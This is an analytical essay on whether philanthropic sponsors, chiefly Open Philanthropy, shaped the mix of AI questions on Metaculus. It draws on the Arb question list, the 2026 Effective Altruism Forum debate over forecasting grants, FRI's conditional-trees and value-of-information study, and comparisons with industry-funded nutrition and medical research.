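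The differences mostly make the questions easier to settle. Checking whether any Fields medallist has worked on AI safety is simpler than counting all who have. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* leaves out the purpose Arb specified, so administrators don't have to decide what the negotiators intended. The new wording is more neutral, but it changes the event being forecast, because a modest agreement to share information about AI projects might count even if it did nothing to stop an arms race. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* sets a stricter test, since a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

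Many of the entries that would have been most useful to Open Philanthropy could not have passed Metaculus's rules, which require a checkable outcome. Arb asked how much $5 million of lobbying would raise the chance of an EU regulation to slow AI down, and how many more organisations would specialise in testing AI systems for flaws if Open Philanthropy spent $25 million on setting them up. These questions bear directly on a funder's decisions, but no administrator could resolve them, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the spending. Fourteen entries ask which numbers to put into a model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Another, which Arb itself marked as hard or impossible to resolve, asks how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from training a system on a much larger scale than GPT-4. The requirement therefore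 favoured questions about public events involving companies, laws and treaties.

Metaculus also influenced the people its sponsor had hired. Several of Arb's entries are about how long it will take AI to be able to do a given share of human work after a system meets the criteria in Metaculus's general AI question. Some of these entries drop the robotics requirement, which involves a model Ferrari. All of them would have been poor candidates for the series, because the approval checklist discourages questions that depend on other Metaculus questions.

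It is hard to say how different Metaculus would be if Open Philanthropy had never commissioned the list. Aldred had co-written an AI safety question that opened on 30 September 2023, four months before the series. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), about a counterpart to the UN's nuclear watchdog, followed eight days later. Without the list, Metaculus would probably still have asked about AI labs and treaties, but it is unlikely to have asked about Fields medallists.

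A place in the series did not guarantee much attention either. On Metaculus, a question series has no prize pool, unlike a tournament. Only 24 people have made forecasts on the question about Fields medallists and 41 on the one about safety teams, far fewer than have forecast the date of general AI.

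## What do critics charge, and how do the funded organisations reply?

The published complaints are that forecasting has achieved too little for its cost, that it has become a branch of AI safety, that it neglects other causes, and that people in the field are wary of criticising its main funder. No prominent critic appears to have argued in print that philanthropic money skewed Metaculus's AI questions, but several of these complaints help in judging how likely that is.

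### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

The main public argument about the money took place on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argued that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without tangible results. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, so he had more reason than most to want forecasting to look useful. He contrasted forecasting with campaigns that had freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and malaria programmes that had saved about 200,000 lives. He also listed AI legislation among the achievements of other effective altruist spending, so he was not objecting to funding work on AI risk.

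His explanation for the grants was cultural. He thought forecasting suits people who enjoy being right when others are wrong, and lets them play a game while feeling that they are improving the world. If he is right, funders supported platforms because they liked forecasting rather than to promote a view of AI. He attacked the usefulness of forecasting but did not accuse any sponsor of choosing slanted questions.

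The $100 million figure is rough. A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, objected that the centre had never received the millions of dollars Abramovitch attributed to it and earned most of its income from clients. He replied that he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets and would correct the post. Even if the figure is about right, Metaculus's five listed awards from Open Philanthropy make up only about 12% of it. Abramovitch wrote that tens of millions had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies predictions by experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy.

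FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied after declaring his interest. He shared many of the concerns but said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior US national security officials. Confidentiality prevented him from giving many details, but he cited FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing tests. Rosenberg said that this had partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests. This was probably the same call for proposals that funded Metaculus's $532,400 tournaments. If so, one set of philanthropically funded forecasts helped bring about another.

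Abramovitch warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Rosenberg's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because FRI shows its confidential case studies mainly to its funders and lets them judge the value. Funders who are satisfied with FRI's influence may well be right, but they are assessing a project they chose to support.

Some participants blamed the funders instead of the forecasters. Movich replied that nobody had forced funders to pay for platforms over applied work. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes a similar complaint from the perspective of someone who had to fight for further funding for applied work while tens of millions went to research and platforms. This is a kind of agenda-setting accusation, since it holds that funders decided what the field would work on, but the dispute was about types of project rather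 than which AI questions to ask. A funder could have changed how it split its money between platforms and consultancy without changing any AI questions, and vice versa.

### Has forecasting become a branch of AI safety?

One commenter said that Rosenberg's reply would be "left mostly empty" without its arguments about AI, and suggested that forecasting, at least as FRI practises it, should perhaps count as a sub-domain of AI safety. It would then have to compete with every other AI safety project for funding, which the commenter expected to be a much harder test.

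Rosenberg accepted most of this. He said that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or research on automating forecasting, and he agreed that funders should compare FRI with other AI projects. Its AI work includes studies of biological risk and of AI's economic effects, as well as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The wording of LEAP's scenarios has led to a separate dispute. Rosenberg argued that funders should consider "AI measurement" alongside AI governance and technical safety research. He said it can be used to estimate AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and so can help governments weigh a policy's drawbacks.

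In this exchange, the 2026 dispute came closest to the charge that philanthropic money steers forecasters toward AI. Rosenberg largely conceded that it does, but defended the choice. His concession doesn't apply to Metaculus, which takes proposals from anyone and has received most of its known philanthropic money as general support. FRI is a research organisation that chooses its subjects and recruits people to answer its questions. The commenter was also asking for a stricter test of value for money, and may not have wanted FRI to ask different questions.

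FRI's studies show how a funder's contacts can influence a project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week FRI exercise in 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy, that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants, who were experts. FRI needed concerned participants because it wanted to understand a disagreement, and it was open about how it found them, but the funder's staff still helped to choose the participants on one side.

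In defining existential catastrophe, FRI also sought the agreement of some leading participants who were concerned about AI. It considered several definitions before settling on extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It had wanted a broader definition that covered a permanent dystopia, but it couldn't write satisfactory resolution criteria for one. These advisers thought the narrower version captured enough of the danger. The need for a checkable outcome therefore excluded a future that many people who worry about AI want to avoid, much as it had kept some of Arb's entries off Metaculus.

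A participant in FRI's earlier persuasion tournament came closer than any of these critics to alleging that the questions themselves were slanted. The participant recalled having to estimate when about 60 different things would cause extinction, and said it felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey meant to sway the people who answer it. The participant was describing a framing effect and did not blame a sponsor. They had been sceptical of such risks beforehand and left the tournament early.

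If the questions did push people toward alarm, the effect was small. The superforecasters in that tournament remained much less worried than the specialists, and in the 2023 exercise the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. These results would have disappointed a sponsor who wanted alarming numbers. During the 2026 dispute, one forum user made the opposite complaint about FRI, calling the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk ludicrous and fearing that FRI's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse.

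### Do other causes get too few questions?

Another commenter wondered whether forecasting is only helpful for AI or whether AI has just attracted more interest. The commenter asked whom the head of an organisation in another field could approach with a question, and which forecasting groups were looking for such ideas. The commenter gave no count of the questions on any platform to support this complaint of neglect.

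The figures in the dispute are guesses about funding. One participant in the discussion of Abramovitch's post guessed that forecasting receives less than $2 million a year of animal welfare funding and perhaps $10 million a year of AI and other long-term funding. The $10 million includes money for METR, which tests AI models and is not a forecasting platform. But the guesses may be low, since another participant reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone granted $15.9 million in 2025.

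Coefficient Giving says openly that the fund supported tournaments on questions relevant to its other focus areas, and it singles out AI and biotechnology as fields where errors of judgement could be disastrous. A tilt toward those subjects would therefore be an intended result of the programme. It is still unclear whether questions on those subjects displaced others on Metaculus or were added to them.

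The case of animal welfare suggests that a determined author could get a cause's questions published. By 2021 Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had written a set of animal welfare questions for Metaculus. They attracted between 25 and 45 forecasters each, but Dullaghan seems to have written most of the comments himself. Metaculus also worked with the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, on a project called Feeding Humanity. Yet in the 2026 discussion a commenter was still seeking support for what they called Metaculus's first animal-focused tournament, whereas its AI progress tournament dates from 2020. Animal welfare may have been at a disadvantage more in prizes and organised attention than in getting questions approved.

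### Were the sponsor's own questions any use?

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, made a more specific complaint about questions that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. In 2021 he argued that a crowd forecast affects an important decision only if the question bears on that decision, the forecast is good enough to trust, and the decision-makers are willing to use it. Many of his colleagues blamed unwilling decision-makers when forecasts had little effect. Lifland put more of the blame on the questions and on forecasters' lack of incentive to work hard on them, because he had seen organisations that wanted forecasts and still did not get useful ones.

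One of his examples was *Forecasting AI Progress*, which he described as a joint tournament of Open Philanthropy and Metaculus. This description makes it more likely that the funder's $100,000 contract helped pay for the tournament. Its questions appear to be the 111 that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 and that Prieto (2023) reviewed for it in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023.

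Lifland expected the tournament to have no real effect on decisions. In the longest-range round on deep learning, most questions had few or no comments, and forecasters mainly had to extend a trend and draw a probability curve around it. When the organisers began to require three comments from each forecaster, the comments were generally brief and uninformative. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, no more than Dullaghan's questions about animals. Lifland acknowledged that writing useful questions is very hard and said he respected Open Philanthropy and Metaculus for trying.

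He wanted questions built around disagreements. A question writer could take one person who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 and another who expects this only after 2100, and look for a near-term event on which their predictions differ. The outcome would be evidence about whose picture of AI was more accurate. If both people expect a test score to rise at the same rate, a question about that score doesn't help settle their dispute, however precisely a crowd predicts it.

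Lifland's account is evidence against the idea that sponsors set the agenda effectively. Open Philanthropy named the subject, paid for the forecasts and got questions that a few dozen people answered with little discussion. Metaculus's general AI question, which has no known sponsor, has drawn far more people. The tournament's failure to inform decisions doesn't prove that no sponsored question ever influenced the public, since a question that is useless to a grantmaker can still interest a journalist. The small number of forecasters is better evidence of limited public influence, although it doesn't show how many people read the results.

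His opinion of the platforms did not improve much. In 2024 he wrote that the publicly visible effects of Metaculus and INFER, another platform funded by Open Philanthropy, seemed underwhelming for the money. In a 2026 comment on the LessWrong copy of Abramovitch's post, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, he agreed that this kind of forecasting did not have a great record, but thought it might become quite useful as AGI approached and important questions became easier to define. He also ran AI forecasting surveys in 2025 and 2026, with hundreds of participants each year. He hoped they would show whether AI was progressing faster than people had expected and who was predicting it best, but did not intend them to inform decisions directly.

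Lifland's remedy could make slant more likely. In 2024 he was most enthusiastic about AI-related forecasting and wanted more questions on the points that divide people who work on AI safety. He also preferred to include people who had thought deeply about the future of AI over superforecasters without special knowledge of it. Such people would probably write questions that matter more to a funder's decisions. But they would also bring their field's assumptions, and questions about what divides AI safety researchers may leave out whatever they all take for granted.

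### Do people avoid criticising the main funder?

The lack of a published accusation is less reassuring if the people best placed to make one depend on the funder. Nuño Sempere, who helped compile Arb's list of questions for Open Philanthropy, also writes a newsletter on forecasting. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) told readers that he felt "a bit more free to speak now" about the funder because a grant connected with the newsletter would not continue. He shared what he had to say only with paying subscribers. The remark is direct evidence that a grantee had held back, but it gives no indication that anyone at the funder had asked him to.

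A smaller incident in 2024 suggests the same thing. When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme, one forum user prefaced some mild criticism by saying that it risked damaging their networks in effective altruism. Another user thought it reflected badly on the movement that such a gentle comment needed a disclaimer. The first user explained that they had meant the ordinary risk of publicly disagreeing with a major funder, and added that Open Philanthropy had a reputation for taking criticism very well.

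Many people have criticised Coefficient Giving's spending on forecasting. Lifland did so in 2021 and 2024, while it was still making grants. In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, a forecaster at the Swift Centre said that the funder's strategy had felt poor and had favoured established organisations over smaller, more inventive projects. An employee of Founders Pledge, which had also made many forecasting grants, thought that effective altruists' enthusiasm for forecasting had outrun the evidence for it. These critics were willing to say that the funder had spent its money badly, but none said that it had slanted the questions.

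Critics may not have been in a position to know whether sponsors influenced the questions. An analyst or contractor who had changed a question to please a sponsor would know, but would have the most to lose by saying so, and some would have a further reason to keep quiet because their work for clients is confidential. The lack of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that no sponsor ever asked for a change. It is somewhat better evidence against an obvious slant in the published questions, because any user can read those and complain without knowing who paid for them.

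### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

Research on industry sponsorship can also help judge whether the suspicion is plausible. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a 2018 scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, surveys 36 existing studies. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies tended to favour work on products, processes and activities they could sell. Seven used internal industry documents to show how companies had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and policy positions. In the remaining ten, researchers described their own experience, and most were aware that a sponsor could affect their priorities.

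A company can influence which questions researchers study without anyone falsifying a result. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had supported scientists who argued that people trying to control their weight focused too much on diet and too little on exercise. A study of the benefits of exercise can be sound, but a drinks company gains if scientists and journalists spend their time on exercise instead of sugar. Critics have a similar worry about forecasting platforms, that sponsors could draw attention to some AI questions and away from others.

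Later work also found a large difference in results. Gary Sacks and colleagues examined articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018 and found that the food industry was involved in about 13% of them. About 56% of those articles reported findings favourable to the industry, compared with about 10% of a sample without industry involvement. Companies could have produced this gap by choosing questions likely to produce favourable answers, influencing the methods or discouraging unwelcome publications.

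These comparisons also have the same weakness as any attempt to blame sponsors for Metaculus's AI questions, because a company may fund scientists who were already studying the subject it prefers. The money then helps them do more of that work without changing their minds. Something similar may have happened at Metaculus, whose co-founder Aguirre took up AI at a time when, he told Filan, AGI still seemed decades away, if not centuries.

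A philanthropy, unlike a drinks company, has no product to sell. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also rely on forecasts themselves, often estimating the chance that a grant will succeed and later checking how they did. A misleading set of AI questions could lead it to waste its own money, whereas a drug company can profit from a misleading trial as long as doctors believe it. This is a good reason to expect a philanthropy to want accurate answers, but a weaker reason to expect a balanced choice of questions, because a funder convinced that AI is the most important subject will sincerely consider questions about AI the most useful.

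Philanthropies can also have positions to defend. Greater public concern about AI would make Coefficient Giving's past grants look wiser and might attract other donors to the same causes. The seven studies of internal documents are the most relevant here because they concern companies that used research topics to support their policies, and a funder with no product can still have policies to support. However, the studies do not show that philanthropies behave the same way. The companies also had hidden commercial motives, while Coefficient Giving publishes its reasons for worrying about AI.

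The worry about a dominant philanthropy has at least one precedent. In a 2007 memo, Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views. He feared that researchers who depended on the same source of money would find it hard to review one another's work independently. The foundation disagreed. Kochi's agency had its own authority to protect, and his memo included no measurement of any change in what scientists studied. But the foundation had no malaria drug to sell, so the danger he described came only from its share of the funding.

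## Do the AI questions lean towards risk or towards capability milestones?

FRI researchers sorted 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms by subject. About half of the labels they gave concerned AI's capabilities or investment in AI, and about a fifth concerned its dangers. The questions therefore leaned towards capability milestones, though the count covers a single period and doesn't separate the platforms. This lean doesn't rule out influence by sponsors concerned about AI risk, because people who fear powerful AI also want to know how soon it will arrive.

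### Sorting 265 questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a new way of writing questions about AI risk and compared the new questions with existing AI questions that would resolve in 2027 or later. Of the 265 existing questions, 253 came from Metaculus and Manifold. The paper left out Manifold questions with fewer than 50 traders because many of the site's less popular questions were duplicates or badly made.

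They used four categories. The first, acceleration, covers what AI can do and how much people invest in it, such as whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years. Social, political and economic questions include whether people will talk to AIs more than to other humans by 2070. Alignment questions include whether researchers will have tools that explain how the most advanced models work. The harms category covers events such as a company's AI system killing at least 1,000 people.

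A question could belong to more than one category, so the 265 platform questions received 396 labels. The table also shows the 75 questions that FRI wrote after interviewing experts, which received 123 labels.

| Category | Platforms: share of labels | Platforms: share of questions | Interviews: share of labels | Interviews: share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities or investment | 48% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
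| Social, political or economic | 33% | 49% | 24% | 39% |
| Alignment | 12% | 18% | 20% | 33% |
| AI harms | 7% | 10% | 20% | 33% |

Nearly three-quarters of the platform questions were at least partly about capabilities or investment. Between 18% and 28% were about risk, meaning alignment, harms or both, depending on how many questions had both labels.

The categories may have affected the result. Three FRI researchers each listed categories for the 75 interview questions, and the team merged the lists with a statistical method that looks for the main ways items differ. The team designed the categories for questions about AI risk and applied them to the platforms' questions afterwards. Someone who had started from the platforms' questions might have given medicine or computer chips its own category.

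The count also can't show whether Metaculus's sponsors had an effect, because the published totals don't separate Metaculus from Manifold. It leaves out questions resolving before 2027, which would exclude most questions about the next model or the next election. It is also old. The team chose two of the questions it studied in detail for their popularity on Metaculus in July 2023. Six months later, Metaculus opened its "Future of AI" series, based on a list that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Arb. If the rest of the set dates from about the same time as those two questions, it would have missed most of that series, which included questions on companies' safety teams.

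### What would people worried about AI ask?

FRI got the interview questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewee then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially raise this estimate, usually for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of the final outcome. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

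FRI's staff turned experts' concerns into measurable questions. One expert feared that AI would lock many people out of control over an important part of their lives, much as a blacklist does. The finished question covers several ways this could happen, such as AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, or stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

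Alignment and harms made up 41% of the labels on the interview questions, compared with 19% on the platforms. To match that share, the platforms would have needed about 147 more such labels beyond their existing 74. McCaslin and colleagues concluded that existing forecasting efforts may underrepresent some of experts' priorities.

However, the experts who set these priorities were unusually worried about extinction. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in FRI's earlier persuasion tournament had said 3%. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and FRI found its first experts through recommendations from its funders and its own contacts. FRI did not claim that the group was representative, and it didn't need to be for testing an interview method. The interviewers also asked for signs of approaching extinction, so a high proportion of questions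 about danger was almost inevitable.

The comparison is still useful for judging sponsor influence because the funder helped choose the experts, so their questions show roughly what people in Open Philanthropy's circle would ask if they were thinking about extinction. Questions about alignment and harm made up a far smaller share of the platforms' questions than of the experts', so if the funder had been trying to fill the platforms with such questions, it had made little progress.

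But capabilities were the largest category in the interviews too. Even when FRI asked people for warning signs of extinction, they often named advances in AI or growing investment. Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind to work with Metaculus on an AI forecasting tournament whose four themes were hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact, none of them about risk. So a sponsor whose main concern is risk could still fund a list made up mostly of capability milestones.

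### Measuring what a question is worth

McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to know which questions would tell forecasters most about the risk of extinction. They used value of information, a measure of how far learning the answer to one question is expected to move a forecast on another, larger question. To calculate it, a forecaster has to give the current probability of extinction, *p*, and the chance of some earlier event, *c*. The forecaster also estimates the probability of extinction if the event happens, *a*. The probability if it doesn't happen, *b*, follows from the other three. The formula is:

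VOI = *c* × D(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*b*, *p*)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will have to shut down an AI system because it has started seizing resources, and she would raise her estimate to 3% if they did. The shutdown scenario therefore accounts for 20% of 3%, or 0.6 percentage points, of her overall 1%. The other 0.4 points come from the 80% chance of no such shutdown, so her estimate without one must be 0.5%.

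Moving from 1% to 3% gives a divergence of 0.01316, and moving from 1% to 0.5% gives 0.00155. Weighted by their chances of 20% and 80%, these add up to a value of information of 0.00387. That number means little alone, so FRI divides it by the maximum possible value, which is that of finding out for certain whether extinction will happen. For a forecaster at 1%, the maximum is 0.0560, so the shutdown question is worth 6.9% of it.

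A question about a milestone can be worth far less even if the milestone is much more likely. Suppose the same forecaster thought an AI system had a 50% chance of passing some test, and would put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1.1% if it passed and 0.9% if it didn't. That question would be worth only 0.09% of the maximum, because the result would barely change her estimate of the risk, even though she would learn something about AI's progress.

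### The ninefold advantage

FRI had seven or eight superforecasters rate each of 23 questions, 13 from interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to respond effectively. The highest-scoring platform question, at 0.28%, was about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

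Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

One rater had a large effect on the ninefold figure. The question about AI locking people out of money or voting averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven raters averaged about 0.5% on the question. That superforecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Leaving out that rater's answer would reduce the advantage from about nine times to about six. FRI kept it on the grounds that an outlier in such a small group may represent a real body of opinion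 in a larger one.

The two sets of questions were also chosen differently. FRI cut its 75 interview questions to a short list mainly by asking superforecasters and its own colleagues for quick ratings, but chose the platform questions mostly for their popularity. Because the interview questions had already been selected for informativeness, they were likely to do better when informativeness was tested again. As a check, FRI included two interview questions drawn at random from the lower half of the first ratings. They averaged 0.14% in the superforecasters' later ratings, about the same as the 0.12% average for the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to prove much, and the quick ratings were not very reliable, since FRI had originally rejected the question that later came top. But the result suggests that a good part of the interview questions' advantage came from selection.

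FRI's comparison also leaves out the best-known capability questions and the most explicit questions about risk. FRI required the ten questions to have yes-or-no answers, which ruled out Metaculus's questions about when weakly general and general AI will arrive. It also excluded questions directly about AI causing extinction.

The choice of extinction as the larger question matters even more. A question scores highly if the event it asks about would make extinction look much more likely, and harm on a huge scale would do that almost by definition. If FRI had asked instead how AI would affect employment, a question about machines matching human intelligence might have scored far higher than one about an AI system hoarding resources. The platform questions were uninformative about extinction, which most of their writers were probably not trying to predict. FRI acknowledges that platforms don't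 set out to maximise value of information and that the popular questions often matter in themselves.

The scores depend on the raters too. Eleven experts worried about AI rated random selections of the questions, with four to six people rating each one. Their average probability of extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. A Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.2% with the experts and 0.14% with the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought machines reaching that level would be hardly any evidence about extinction, while the experts considered it an important warning. For people who already expect powerful AI to be dangerous, a question about when it will arrive is therefore a question about risk. FRI warns that such small groups may not represent anyone else, but the pattern fits the interviews.

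As part of the study, FRI also posted its question about extinction and four of its most informative indicators on Manifold and Metaculus. Three of the indicators concern harm or power-seeking by AI, and the fourth concerns revenue from deep learning. Open Philanthropy's money therefore led to new questions about AI risk on Metaculus, but it does not appear among Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus because it funded a research project at another organisation. Five questions would barely change the overall mix. FRI also hoped that platforms would sort their questions by value of information on major topics such as existential risk from AI. If Metaculus did this, questions about harm would become more prominent even if nobody wrote more of them.

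### What would a balanced list look like?

Whether a list of questions is skewed depends on the baseline it is compared with. Compared with the questions from FRI's expert interviews, the platforms asked too little about risk. Another baseline could give the opposite result. For example, if 10% of newspaper articles about AI were about its dangers, the platforms would be overemphasizing risk relative to the press, since 19% of their labels were on alignment and harms.

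A survey of AI researchers would draw on people who know the subject, but its result would depend heavily on which researchers took part, as the difference between FRI's two groups of experts suggests. Asking them about their concerns would also leave out the benefits they hope for, so a list of questions based on their answers would lean towards risk. It would be better to ask them which future events they most want forecasts of, and to include people who build medical or industrial systems as well as those who study AI safety.

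Public concern is a more defensible standard for a company that describes itself as working for the public benefit. But people may worry most about things that are already happening or that no administrator could check. The fear that children will stop learning to think for themselves, for example, is serious but would be very difficult to turn into a Metaculus question. A platform that fully shared the public's priorities could still ask more questions about test scores, because those are easier to resolve.

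News coverage is the easiest of these to count, and it would show whether questions about AI increased simply because events did. But journalists mostly cover what has just happened, while forecasting is often most useful for events that haven't yet become news. Coverage also depends partly on the questions themselves. When The Decoder reported the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, the platform's question became part of the coverage it would be measured against.

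People who disagree about AI will choose different baselines, so no baseline will settle the argument. Comparing a platform's questions before and after each grant avoids some of this problem, because it doesn't require agreement on the ideal balance of questions. FRI published its list of platform questions, so someone could separate the two main platforms and look up when each question opened. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the sponsor or the staff it paid for wanted the new questions.

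### Do users want these questions anyway?

Users may want AI questions without encouragement from sponsors. McCaslin and colleagues recorded the top five questions on Metaculus on 25 July 2024, a few days after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Two were about the American election, and the other three, none of which has a known sponsor, were about AI. One asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other two asked whether an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI, and how many digital people there would be by then, if any.

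The list fits the idea that Metaculus's users are simply very interested in AI, including its stranger possibilities. AI took more of the top places than politics, even during an election campaign. But the list covers only one day, and FRI doesn't explain how Metaculus ranked the questions. A platform can also help make a question popular by displaying it prominently.

Who writes a question also affects how popular it is. On Manifold, the AI question with the most traders, about AI making films, had 1,023, while the most popular one by someone who wasn't a public figure, about a language model playing chess, had 355. Both had a value of information of 0.00%, so traders were evidently not choosing them for what they revealed about extinction. FRI limited the number of questions by famous writers such as Scott Alexander because it thought these questions were popular mainly because of the writers'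 personal following.

The general AI question was more popular than Open Philanthropy's early tournament, which also suggests that users' interests matter more than commissions. But sponsors may still have influenced who the users are. If a platform's funding and recruitment attract effective altruists and people worried about AI risk, those users will submit more AI questions.

### A tournament for bots, mostly about politics

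One set of questions that probably had an AI-risk sponsor had little to do with AI. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025 and used a language model to sort them into ten subjects. Domestic politics accounted for 35 questions and geopolitics and conflict for 29, together 57% of the set. Another 16 were about business, and only six were about science and technology, including one about where the satellite internet service Starlink would be available.

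Murphy's 113 questions are only part of the tournament. Metaculus reported 348 questions, 58% of them yes-or-no. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which also tested language models, used all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions, so Murphy's set covers a little over half of those. Metaculus says the full tournament covered subjects including geopolitics, economics, elections, sports and technology. The unexamined questions could include more about AI, but nothing in this description suggests that AI dominated them.

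The funder was probably Open Philanthropy, through its $532,400 award. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* lists the award under potential risks from advanced AI, whereas it lists its platform grants to Metaculus under forecasting. There seems to be no public confirmation that the award paid for this quarter. If it did, money intended to reduce AI risk also paid for questions on other subjects, including a state of emergency in Samoa and Harvard's tax status.

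This is weak evidence about the rest of Metaculus. The sponsor wanted to learn how well the bots could forecast, and a wide range of subjects tests that better than a narrow one. Metaculus also launched about 50 questions a week and needed answers within the quarter, so the tournament could not include long-term questions about general AI in 2030 or extinction by 2100.

When the series began in 2024, Metaculus said its questions would come from a quarterly contest for humans, the regular list of questions, modified versions of existing questions, and easily checked figures such as official economic statistics. In 2026 it was still combining questions from its main site with others written for the bots, at a rate of 300 to 500 a season. It also runs a smaller contest every two weeks in which software creates and resolves all the questions. Automation leaves a sponsor less room to influence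 individual questions, though whoever writes the software's instructions can influence all of them.

### A small count from 2026

FRI's count appears to be the most recent one published. A list of 24 AI questions that Metaculus displayed in June 2026 gives a rough idea of the later mix. The table assigns each question to one group by its main subject and adds up the forecasters in each group. Many people will have forecast several questions, so the totals measure activity rather than the number of people.

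| Main subject | Questions | Forecasters, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | About 4,050 |
| Harm or catastrophe | 3 | 813 |
| Chips and China | 5 | 269 |
| Politics, law and society | 7 | 200 |
| The AI industry | 3 | 154 |

Of the six capability questions, two are about general AI, two about benchmark scores, one about an IQ test and one about whether AI will beat a team of professional forecasters. The harm group has two "Ragnarök" questions about an AI catastrophe and one about whether a robot or AI would injure somebody. The industry questions cover the revenue of the top two AI companies, how many new laboratories will join the leaders and what type of group will build transformative AI first. The politics, law and society group ranges from employment and nationalisation to a hit song made by AI.

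Three of the 24 questions (12.5%) are about harm or catastrophe. Two questions in the politics group could reasonably move there, one on a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models and one on helping users to recognise AI-made content, which would raise the total to five (21%). The range is similar to FRI's, but the two counts don't establish that the mix has stayed the same, because 24 questions are very few, Metaculus's software set the order of the list, and FRI allowed several labels for each question.

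Capability milestones made up only a quarter of the questions in the table but drew most of the forecasting activity, with the two questions on general AI accounting for about two-thirds of the total. The two "Ragnarök" questions came next, with 468 and 329 forecasters, and no other question had more than 185. Forecasters were thus most interested in when general AI would arrive and whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less interested in laws, jobs or chips.

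The five questions about chips and China are the most likely sign of an outside organisation's influence, since at least one closely matches a question in Metaculus's tournament for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If the other four have the same origin, a single partner accounts for about a fifth of the list. These questions are mainly about neither capability milestones nor catastrophe, so counting only risk and capability questions would miss this kind of influence.

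## How much can wording and the choice of milestone change a forecast?

Two questions about the same kind of AI progress can produce forecasts decades apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and that forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Neither group had any obvious reason to answer dishonestly.

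Wording can change people's estimate of the same event, which is called a framing effect. People who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it (anchoring), and people choosing from a range of options may assume that the range is sensible. Wording can also change which event is being forecast, when a question writer turns a vague idea into a specific milestone. Good forecasters may learn to resist an anchor, but they can't correct for a badly chosen milestone, because their job is to forecast the event as written.

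### One in 20 or one in 15 million

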